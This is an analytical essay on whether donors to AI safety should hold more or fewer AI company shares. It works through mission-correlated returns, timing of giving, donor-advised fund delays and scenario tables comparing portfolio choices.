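Jonathan Harris makes a more general version of this argument in *When to diversify?*, which he drafted earlier in 2022 and published soon after FTX collapsed. He treats the covariance between an investment's return and future impact per dollar as part of the return, and calls it a "mission-correlated return". This covariance equals the volatility of the investment, times the volatility of impact per dollar, times the correlation between the investment's return and impact per dollar.

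Harris's first example is a risky company that makes up 30% of effective altruism donors' combined wealth. When the company does well, those donors are all richer and the next dollar does less good. When it fails, they are all poorer, and a donor who held something else can fill the most serious funding gaps. He expected the penalty for sharing such a concentrated position to be the largest mission-correlated return most donors face.

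The formula gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the company's shares have a volatility of 50% and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as the total grows. A typical good year for the shares raises the total by 15% and lowers the value of the next dollar by about as much. The covariance is 0.5 × −0.15 = −0.075, so owning the shares costs the donor the equivalent of 7.5 percentage points of return a year. For comparison, Harris puts the expected returns of ordinary investments at 0–15%.

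In his second example, AI shares have a *positive* mission-correlated return, because the donor cares only about AI risk and expects a dollar to do more good when AI progress is fast. Harris used a correlation of 30%, based on Dickens's research, and thought such a donor might reasonably hold 20% of their portfolio in AI shares.

The two effects act in opposite directions. Say AI shares have a volatility of 30%, the importance of AI safety work has a volatility of 15%, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The benefit is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.15, or about 1.4 percentage points a year. If other safety donors hold 30% of their money in AI shares, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.3², or 2.7 points a year. The benefit and penalty are equal when other donors hold 15% of their money in AI shares.

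Other safety donors now hold far more than that. In the middle estimate, about 94% of the money depends on AI companies. The AI example was more reasonable when Harris wrote it, because effective altruism's main fortunes then came from Facebook and cryptocurrency. His general advice was to make a donation portfolio as uncorrelated as reasonably possible with what other donors hold, and it applies more strongly to AI safety now. But yearly volatility probably understates how much more important a fast world could be, as it did in Dickens's model, so these figures don't settle the question.

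### Giving before the new donors arrive

Donors can also respond to other people's wealth by giving sooner. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project at SecureBio, argued that small donors should give more before Anthropic's employees could sell their shares. He usually gave half his income and was considering giving some of his savings too.

He imagined a charity that would receive $1M from other donors that year and $10M the next. Someone with $200,000 could give it all in the first year or split it evenly between the two. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% if given in the first year, but by only 1% if given in the second. Growing a programme also takes time, so he thought money that prepared organisations to use later donations would be especially valuable.

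Readers raised several objections:

- Anthropic might never go public. One reader put the chance of that at 50%, yet the listing came less than a year later.
- People who become rich often keep money they had meant to give away. This remains a serious worry while most of the employees' shares are locked.
- Large funders can see the same wave coming. If they expect money to do less good next year, they can spend more this year, and a small donor gains little by doing the same.

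The last objection is the strongest in theory, but large funders don't seem to have evened out the value of a dollar across years. Manifund's figures suggest that AI safety giving will be two to three times as large in 2026 as in 2025, mostly because existing funders are giving more. If each doubling of yearly spending halves the value of an additional dollar, a dollar given when Kaufman wrote did two to three times as much good as one given a year later. New organisations may have created better uses for money since then, which would reduce the difference.

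An investor is choosing between giving now and waiting. In the two-world example, giving the $100M away immediately produced 200 units of good, compared with 400 for the diversified portfolio and 500 for the AI-heavy one. A dollar given now would therefore have to do twice as much good as a later one to match the diversified portfolio, and two and a half times as much to match the AI-heavy one. That is plausible for a charity that expects its funding to increase tenfold next year, but less so for one that new AI donors will probably ignore.

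### When other donors' money doesn't count

The rule so far treats every dollar of AI wealth as a substitute for a dollar from the marginal funder. But some of that money won't fund the same work, or will arrive too late to fund any work.

A discount changes the result only if it reduces the fast world's total by a larger percentage than the slow world's. If donors give half of what they pledged in both worlds, the fast world's total falls from $150B to $75B and the slow world's from $30B to $15B, so the ratio is still five. But pledges from people at AI companies make up a larger share of the money in the fast world. Suppose they account for $140B of the $150B in the fast world and $20B of the $30B in the slow world, and other donors provide the remaining $10B in each.

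| What happens to the AI companies' money | Total in the fast world | Total in the slow world | How many times as important the fast world must be | *k* if it is three times as important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it counts | $150B | $30B | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Half the pledges fail | $80B | $20B | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| Half arrives too late in the fast world | $80B | $30B | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Both of these | $45B | $20B | 2.3 | 1.3 |
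| Only a tenth could fund the donor's kind of work | $24B | $12B | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| All three | $13.5B | $11B | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A donor who thinks the fast world is three times as important should avoid AI shares in the first two cases and hold them in the other four.

Broken pledges matter least by themselves, because they reduce both totals. Delay matters more. Many employees will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which pay out about a quarter of their assets a year, according to Allardice and Goldberg. At that rate, 44% of the money would leave these funds in two years and 90% in eight, and some of it would just move to other donor-advised funds. Founders working long hours during a fast transition may also postpone decisions about giving until it's over.

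The large holders' delay restores the case for owning AI shares only if the marginal funder can sell shares and make grants sooner than they can. A foundation with grants ready and shares it can sell this week can do so. One that bought private OpenAI shares probably has to wait to sell, as the other holders do.

The "kind of work" row matters most to donors who support critics of AI companies. Transformer thought it reasonable to suspect that little of the Anthropic money would reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. If most of the new donors avoid such groups, funding for critics may be about as scarce when AI progress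 is fast as when it is slow, and donors who support them can ignore most of the AI wealth.

METR doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, while Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Donations from independent donors are therefore harder to replace at METR than at Epoch AI, although METR might not welcome a donor with a large stake in a company it evaluates. Owning a broad fund of AI shares would create less of a conflict than owning equity in a lab.

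Political work is another partial exception. Donor-advised funds can't support candidates, and Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Most of the roughly $144B in that fund, the employees' pledges and the match therefore can't replace money from donors who can give to campaigns. That alone doesn't show that political money is scarce, though, because Anthropic has separately given $40M this year to Public First Action.

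Even restricted money can help indirectly. If Anthropic's employees pay for alignment research, donors who used to fund it can move their money to critics or campaigns. A marginal funder should count some of that effect, perhaps by asking other donors what they would stop funding if new money arrived. If many of them could name something, the one-tenth figure in the table would be too pessimistic.

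### Large funders and small ones

A small donor's purchases don't change the totals, so under the rule it should tilt towards AI as far as its tolerance for risk allows whenever *k* is above 1. Harris notes that in theory small donors should be willing to take much larger risks than large ones, because they use up so little of the field's opportunities. In practice, he expected the difference to be much smaller because of limits on small accounts and doubts about the model.

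Large funders change the totals themselves. Suppose the fast world is eight times as important, the totals are $150B and $30B, and investors can give up a dollar in the slow world to gain one in the fast world, at even odds. If donors shift *x* billion dollars in this way, the value of another dollar is equal in both worlds when:

8 / (150 + *x*) = 1 / (30 − *x*)

The solution is *x* = 10, with totals of $160B and $20B. A single funder that shifted $20B would overshoot, and so would 200 foundations that each shifted $100M without noticing that the others were doing the same.

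If the fast world is only three times as important, the best move is to shift $15B the other way, for totals of $135B and $45B. The obvious people to do this are the ones who own most of the AI shares. Anthropic's founders wouldn't have to give up control to sell, because each keeps a say in the founders' controlling vote even if they keep just 2% of the shares they had at the listing, as Sataua explains. But lock-ups prevent most sales for now, and sales by founders on that scale could push the price down. Selling would be even harder for the OpenAI Foundation, because its stake of around $300B is in a company that isn't listed.

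Until these holders diversify, small donors can partly offset their concentration in AI by owning less of it than they otherwise would. That advice could change quickly. Suppose that after November 2027 the holders of AI fortunes moved half their wealth into assets worth the same in both worlds, without reducing its expected value. The fast world's total would fall from $150B to $120B, and the slow world's would rise from $30B to $60B. Buying AI shares would then make sense for small donors who think the fast world is more than twice as important as the slow one, so a donor who thinks it is three times as important should start buying them.

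## Choosing to tilt towards AI, away from it, or neither way

Two donors who both avoid AI shares may have opposite views of the future. One thinks worlds where AI progress is slow are safer and offer more opportunities worth funding. The other fears that a slow race between countries would end in dictatorship, and wants money ready to help prevent it. Avoiding AI shares would widen the gap between good and bad outcomes if the first donor is right, and narrow it if the second is.

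Harris classifies mission-correlated investments by whether an asset's returns rise or fall with impact per dollar, and by whether impact per dollar is higher in good worlds or bad ones. Only the first affects how much of the asset to hold. The second determines whether the strategy counts as hedging or leveraging.

His main example is a donor to animal welfare. Meat producers do well when people eat more meat, which this donor considers the bad world. If the remaining meat eaters get harder to persuade as alternatives spread, a dollar does more good in the bad world, so the donor should own more shares in meat producers. But if the spread of alternatives shows that they can also succeed in other countries, a dollar does more good in the good world, so the donor should own fewer.

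The same classification covers four reasons to hold more or fewer AI shares.

| | A dollar does more good in bad worlds (hedging) | A dollar does more good in good worlds (leveraging) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold more AI shares | Fast worlds are more dangerous, and safety grants achieve more in them. | AI shares pay most if the transition goes well, and the donor wants wealth to use afterwards. |
| Hold fewer AI shares | Slow worlds are worse, and grants achieve more in them. | Slow worlds are safer, and grants achieve more in them because there is time to use the money. |

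The top-right case works only if property rights survive and AI shares really do pay most after good transitions.

Whether selling AI shares is hedging or leveraging also depends on the donor's cause. Lewars (2026) argues in *Most donors get risk wrong* that a donated dollar will be worth most if AI valuations crash, because so many large donors would lose their money at once. A crash is simply bad news for someone who funds malaria nets, so selling AI shares beforehand is hedging. But for an AI safety donor, a crash might also mean slower and safer progress, in which case the same sale would be leveraging.

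One former holder of OpenAI equity says they sold it in 2025 mostly for a personal version of this reason. They thought that if they and their partner were still alive in 2040 to enjoy the money, the shares would probably have become worthless.

### Should an altruist mind a wider spread?

The case for leveraging is that donors can do more good with their money in some good worlds. A slow world, for example, may be safer and also give donors enough time to use their money well. But avoiding AI shares just because slow worlds are nicer is the same mistake as buying them just because fast worlds are frightening.

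To compare hedging with leveraging, suppose the fast and slow worlds are equally likely. Without the donor, the fast world contains 1,000 units of good and the slow world contains 2,000. The diversified portfolio pays $200M in both. The tilted portfolio pays $300M in the world where a dollar does three units of good and $100M in the world where it does one.

| A dollar does more good in the... | Portfolio | Total good, fast world | Total good, slow world | Average | Gap |
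|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast world | Diversified | 1,600 | 2,200 | 1,900 | 600 |
| fast world | Towards AI (hedging) | 1,900 | 2,100 | 2,000 | 200 |
| slow world | Diversified | 1,200 | 2,600 | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| slow world | Away from AI (leveraging) | 1,100 | 2,900 | 2,000 | 1,800 |

Both tilts raise the average by 100. Hedging also narrows the gap between the good and bad worlds, so it appeals to people who dislike risk as well as people who care only about the average. A donor who leverages accepts a worse outcome in the bad world in exchange for a much better one in the good world.

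There are decent reasons to care which world gets the help. Some people think the same amount of help matters more when it goes to those who are worse off. The two strategies also differ in which world loses out if the donor is mistaken. If a leveraging donor is wrong, and a dollar does more good in the fast world after all, the fast world ends up with 1,300 units instead of the 1,600 a diversified portfolio would have given it. If a hedging donor makes the equivalent mistake, the slow world loses 300 units, but it was better off to begin with.

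But a small donor has almost no effect on the gap between the two worlds. The gap is also the wrong thing to worry about if the outcome is all or nothing. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and humanity has a 50% chance of keeping control in the fast one and a 90% chance in the slow one, for an overall chance of 70%. Adding two percentage points in the slow world raises the overall chance to 71%, while adding one in the fast world raises it only to 70.5%. Choosing the smaller improvement because it narrows the gap would leave humanity less likely to keep control.

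A donor working on takeover risk has little reason to give up expected good for a narrower range of outcomes. A donor trying to improve the quality of the future has more reason to care about that range, because quality comes in degrees. Either could reasonably ask for better evidence before using leverage, given where a mistake would do harm.

### Three worlds, three portfolios

The following example, with invented numbers, combines importance, delay and other funders' money. A foundation can choose between three portfolios, each with an expected value of $215M.

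| | Fast world | Middle world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Portfolio tilted towards AI | $400M | $200M | $50M |
| Even portfolio | $215M | $215M | $215M |
| Portfolio tilted away from AI | $80M | $230M | $330M |
| Importance | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usable share | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Other funders' usable money, relative to the slow world | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Start with importance alone. Multiplying each probability by the payoff and the importance gives the AI portfolio's score:

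0.3 × 400 × 6 + 0.4 × 200 × 4 + 0.3 × 50 × 1 = 1,055

The even portfolio scores 796 and the one tilted away from AI scores 611. On the analysis so far, a foundation would do much better to buy AI shares.

Some of the money will arrive too late, though, and other funders will also be richer when progress is fast. With logarithmic returns, impact per dollar is therefore importance times the usable share, divided by other funders' relative wealth:

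- fast world: 6 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.8
- middle world: 4 × 0.9 / 2 = 1.8
- slow world: 1 × 1 / 1 = 1.0

The AI portfolio now scores:

0.3 × 400 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 200 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 50 × 1.0 = 255

The same calculation gives 271 for the even portfolio and 284 for the one tilted away from AI, so the order has reversed.

| What the calculation includes | Towards AI | Even | Away from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance only | 1,055 | 796 | 611 |
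| Importance and delay | 591 | 529 | 488 |
| Importance and other funders | 415 | 366 | 331 |
| All three | 255 | 271 | 284 |

A foundation that allowed for either delay or other funders, but not both, would still buy AI shares. With both corrections, tilting away from AI does 11% more good than tilting towards it. This margin is much smaller than the original one, when tilting towards AI did 73% more good than tilting away on importance alone.

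### What reverses the result

The table changes one input at a time and shows when the AI portfolio becomes the best of the three again.

| Input | In the example | The AI portfolio wins if it is... |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the fast world | 6 | above 8.25 |
| Usable share in the fast world | 40% | above 55% |
| Other funders' usable money in the fast world | 3 | below about 2.2 |
| Importance of the slow world | 1 | below about 0.66 |
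| Other funders' usable money in the slow world | 1 | above about 1.5 |
| Importance of the middle world | 4 | no value is enough |
| Probability of the fast world, with the slow world's falling to match | 30% | above about 35% |

Errors about the middle world matter little because the three portfolios pay similar amounts there, but small errors about the fast world can together change which portfolio is favoured. Raising the fast world's importance from 6 to 7 and its usable share from 40% to 48% would be enough to favour AI shares, and nobody can estimate either number that precisely.

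The result would also reverse if AI labour could absorb a lot of money. If this raised the usable share in the fast world to 80%, the AI portfolio would score 351, the even one 323 and the one tilted away 303. It could also make other funders' wealth less of a problem, since everyone could buy research without competing for the same few people. If other funders' extra money cut the value of a dollar in the fast world by half instead of two-thirds, the AI portfolio would score highest, by 303 to 293, even with a usable share of only 40%.

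However, this depends on what the computation costs and who can buy it. With a usable share of 80%, if the cost of each unit of research rose by 50% in the fast world, the three portfolios would be almost tied, with the one tilted away from AI slightly ahead. AI labour might also be useful in the slow world, and if it raised impact per dollar there by more than about 57%, tilting away from AI would again be the best choice.

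The even portfolio never comes first in these tests. Because the calculation assumes that each of the foundation's dollars does as much good as the one before, a small advantage is enough to justify moving all the money. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), Dickens likewise argues that, for small changes, the next dollar is best put either entirely in the hedge or entirely outside it. Real foundations have reasons to stop before moving everything, including the risk of running out of money for their grantees.

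Simple scenario models can also easily leave out something important, as *When to diversify?* warns. The three-world example has no fast world in which AI shares *fall*, which could happen if competition wiped out AI companies' profits or a government took over the companies. Other funders would be poor too. If their wealth fell to its slow-world level, impact per dollar would be 6 × 0.4 / 1, or 2.4, which is higher than in any of the three worlds, but the AI portfolio would be worth the least.

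Ideally, a donor would own something that paid out whenever AI progress was fast, no matter who profited from it. Dickens considered asking an investment bank for an "AI progress swap" that would do this. He expected it to be expensive, and thought that even a modest negative return would outweigh the benefit of payouts that tracked AI progress more closely.

### A procedure for a real funder

A funder could work through the decision in this order:

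1. Set aside the money it has promised to grantees and the money it can spend well over the next year or two.
2. Add up the AI exposure it already has.
3. Estimate how much of the remaining money it could use in a fast world, starting with how long its last few grants took to produce anything useful.
4. Ask the other funders of the same work what they own, when they can sell it and what they would pay for.
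5. Estimate how important each world is, with help from people who disagree about the shape of the research curve.
6. Calculate the scores, change the inputs one at a time, and decide how large a tilt the result can justify.

When a donor spends may matter more than which shares it holds. MacAskill, in a draft quoted by his critics, estimated that a large donor might want to give away about 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) argues for 30–50%. In its example, a donor has $1B, which would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold, new donors' AI wealth will also have grown tenfold, from $100B a year to $1T, and the donor's $10B will be about 1% of the total.

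This is a good argument for giving early, but not for avoiding AI shares while waiting. The donor's fraction of total funding would fall from half to 1% even if AI shares didn't rise, because the new donors would still arrive. If AI shares rose tenfold, a donor who had kept $1B in cash would have only 0.1%.

The usable share comes before importance because the funder can measure part of it by looking up when it is allowed to sell and how long its grants took. Importance is harder to estimate and affects the answer at least as much, so more precise estimates of the other inputs won't make the answer precise. In the example, the AI portfolio does better if impact per dollar in the fast world is about 38% higher, whichever input causes the difference.

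*When to diversify?* recommends starting with a formula that multiplies two volatilities and a correlation. The formula is quick to use, but it works best over short periods and for assets that aren't very volatile, so it is poorly suited to AI shares before a transition. Working through a few scenarios is a useful check on the result. A full simulation can include more possibilities, but bad assumptions are harder to spot in it, so it is probably worthwhile only for a large fund.

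### How large a tilt

A funder who knows which way to tilt still has to decide how much. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* points out that Roth Tran's proof implies only that the right amount of hedging is above zero.

The estimated benefit of tilting towards AI depends heavily on the assumptions. An early spreadsheet assumed that money was ten times as useful if transformative AI came soon, and that AI companies would return 20% a year in that case but no more than the market on average. Under those assumptions, holding only AI companies was equivalent to earning an extra 2% a year. A second participant lowered the expected return to account for volatility, which turned the benefit into a loss of 1.1% a year. When money was assumed to be a hundred times as useful, the result was a gain of 24%. An extension of the model put the best AI allocation at about 8%, with the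 caveat that other fairly arbitrary inputs could easily move it up or down.

A funder should therefore choose a tilt it could accept if the estimate was wrong. One test is whether it could still pay its grantees after AI shares fell by 80%. Dickens calculated that an investor who borrowed enough to hold $1.60 of US shares for every dollar of wealth would have lost 96% between 1929 and 1932. Someone hedging against a transition in the 2030s needs a position they can hold until then.

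Investing in one company adds a risk that has little to do with the speed of AI. Lewars cites a study of about 26,000 US shares since 1926, in which 4% of companies accounted for all of the market's net gain and the most common result was a total loss. Anthropic may be in the 4%, but a donor who wants exposure to AI progress can buy a basket of companies and rely less on guessing the winner.

### When to do nothing

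Holding the same share of AI as the market is reasonable when the expected gain from a tilt is small. In the example, moving from the even portfolio to the one tilted away from AI raises the score from 271 to 284. If taxes, fees and a poor sale price together took 5% of the payoff, they would cancel that gain.

Tilting neither way also makes sense if no available asset follows AI progress closely enough, or if the donor might switch causes. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* gives both as practical reasons not to hedge. For example, a donor who may decide in 2030 that pandemics matter more should be careful about building a portfolio around AI safety.

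Uncertainty about the inputs isn't enough by itself to justify tilting neither way. A funder who cares about expected good should average impact per dollar over its range of guesses, and high guesses raise that average more than low ones reduce it. Suppose impact per dollar in the fast world is equally likely to be a third of the 0.8 in the example or three times as high. The average is then about 1.3, which is enough to make the AI portfolio better. If impact per dollar in the slow world is just as uncertain, its average rises too, and tilting away from AI is again the better choice. The funder should do this calculation before choosing neutrality because of its uncertainty.

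The neutral position is the diversified portfolio that the donor would hold if they had no views about the mission. Keeping a fortune in one AI company is therefore also a tilt towards AI, even if the owner never chose to tilt.

### News that should change the position

It helps to write down in advance the reasons for the tilt and the events that would overturn them, because a funder can always find a reason to keep shares that are going up. In one discussion of donors who own AI shares, a critic mocked the promise to sell and donate them eventually, but "just not yet".

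| News | What it changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders sell much of their stock and diversify | Other donors' wealth depends less on AI | Towards AI |
| The founders make binding gifts of AI shares to safety funds | More of their wealth counts as safety funding in fast worlds | Away from AI |
| AI systems produce open-ended research that reviewers would have paid people to do | The usable share in fast worlds rises | Towards AI |
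| AI companies keep their best models from outsiders | Money buys less research in fast worlds | Away from AI |
| Governments fund much more safety work, but only if progress is slow | Extra money does less good in slow worlds | Towards AI |

These directions assume logarithmic returns. An S-shaped curve could reverse the ones that depend on other donors' money.

A forecast that AI will advance sooner doesn't by itself determine whether to tilt towards AI or away from it, because it makes fast progress more likely but also implies less time to use the money. If every other investor has read the same forecast, AI shares may already cost more.

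When AI shares rise, a foundation that holds them has reason to check the size of its position. If it has 20% of its money in AI shares and they triple while the rest stays flat, AI makes up 43% of the portfolio. The foundation should then sell some of the shares, unless it wanted a tilt that large.

### Common mistakes

A funder can easily count the same delay twice. Suppose the importance scores of 6 and 4 already allowed for money arriving too late. Multiplying them by the usable shares would then reduce the AI portfolio's score from 415 to 255 and make the best option look like the worst.

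Counting the delay on only one side has the same effect. The figures of 3, 2 and 1 for other funders count only money they can use in time. If those figures were totals before any delay, and everyone's money were delayed equally, the shares usable in time would cancel out under logarithmic returns. The AI portfolio would again win with a score of 415. A foundation therefore needs to know whether its money will be delayed more than other funders' money.

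Buying AI shares because you expect high returns is ordinary profit-seeking, and treating it as a hedge is another mistake. MacAskill and Davidson make a case for high returns in the Forethought podcast, suggesting that someone who takes transformative AI seriously should expect perhaps 10 to 100 times their investment, and that the market doesn't seem to have priced this in.

In the three-world example, suppose the foundation thinks the fast world has a 40% chance and the slow world 20%, but can still buy the portfolios with the same payoffs. The AI portfolio's expected wealth rises to $250M, and it scores 282, compared with 267 for the even portfolio and 257 for the one tilted away from AI. But the covariance between its wealth and impact per dollar is −28, so the AI portfolio scores highest only because it is expected to make more money. If other investors came to share the forecast and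 bid up its price, the foundation would no longer have that reason to own it.

Donors also forget how much exposure to AI they already have. A broad US index fund holds a lot of technology companies, and an AI company employee's salary, bonus and unsold shares all depend on the same business. A donor that wants 20% of its wealth in AI is already over its target if all its wealth is in an index fund with 25% in AI companies. Someone whose safety job depends on donations from Anthropic's staff has some of the same exposure, because they could lose both their savings and their income in a crash.

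Some of this exposure is involuntary, since lock-ups prevent people from selling. But Lewars reports that when Anthropic let staff sell some shares in April 2026, buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted because staff chose to keep them. The company's value then rose sharply, so staff who kept their shares gained. Keeping them also tied more of those donors' future giving to the same shares that most of the field's other large donors own.
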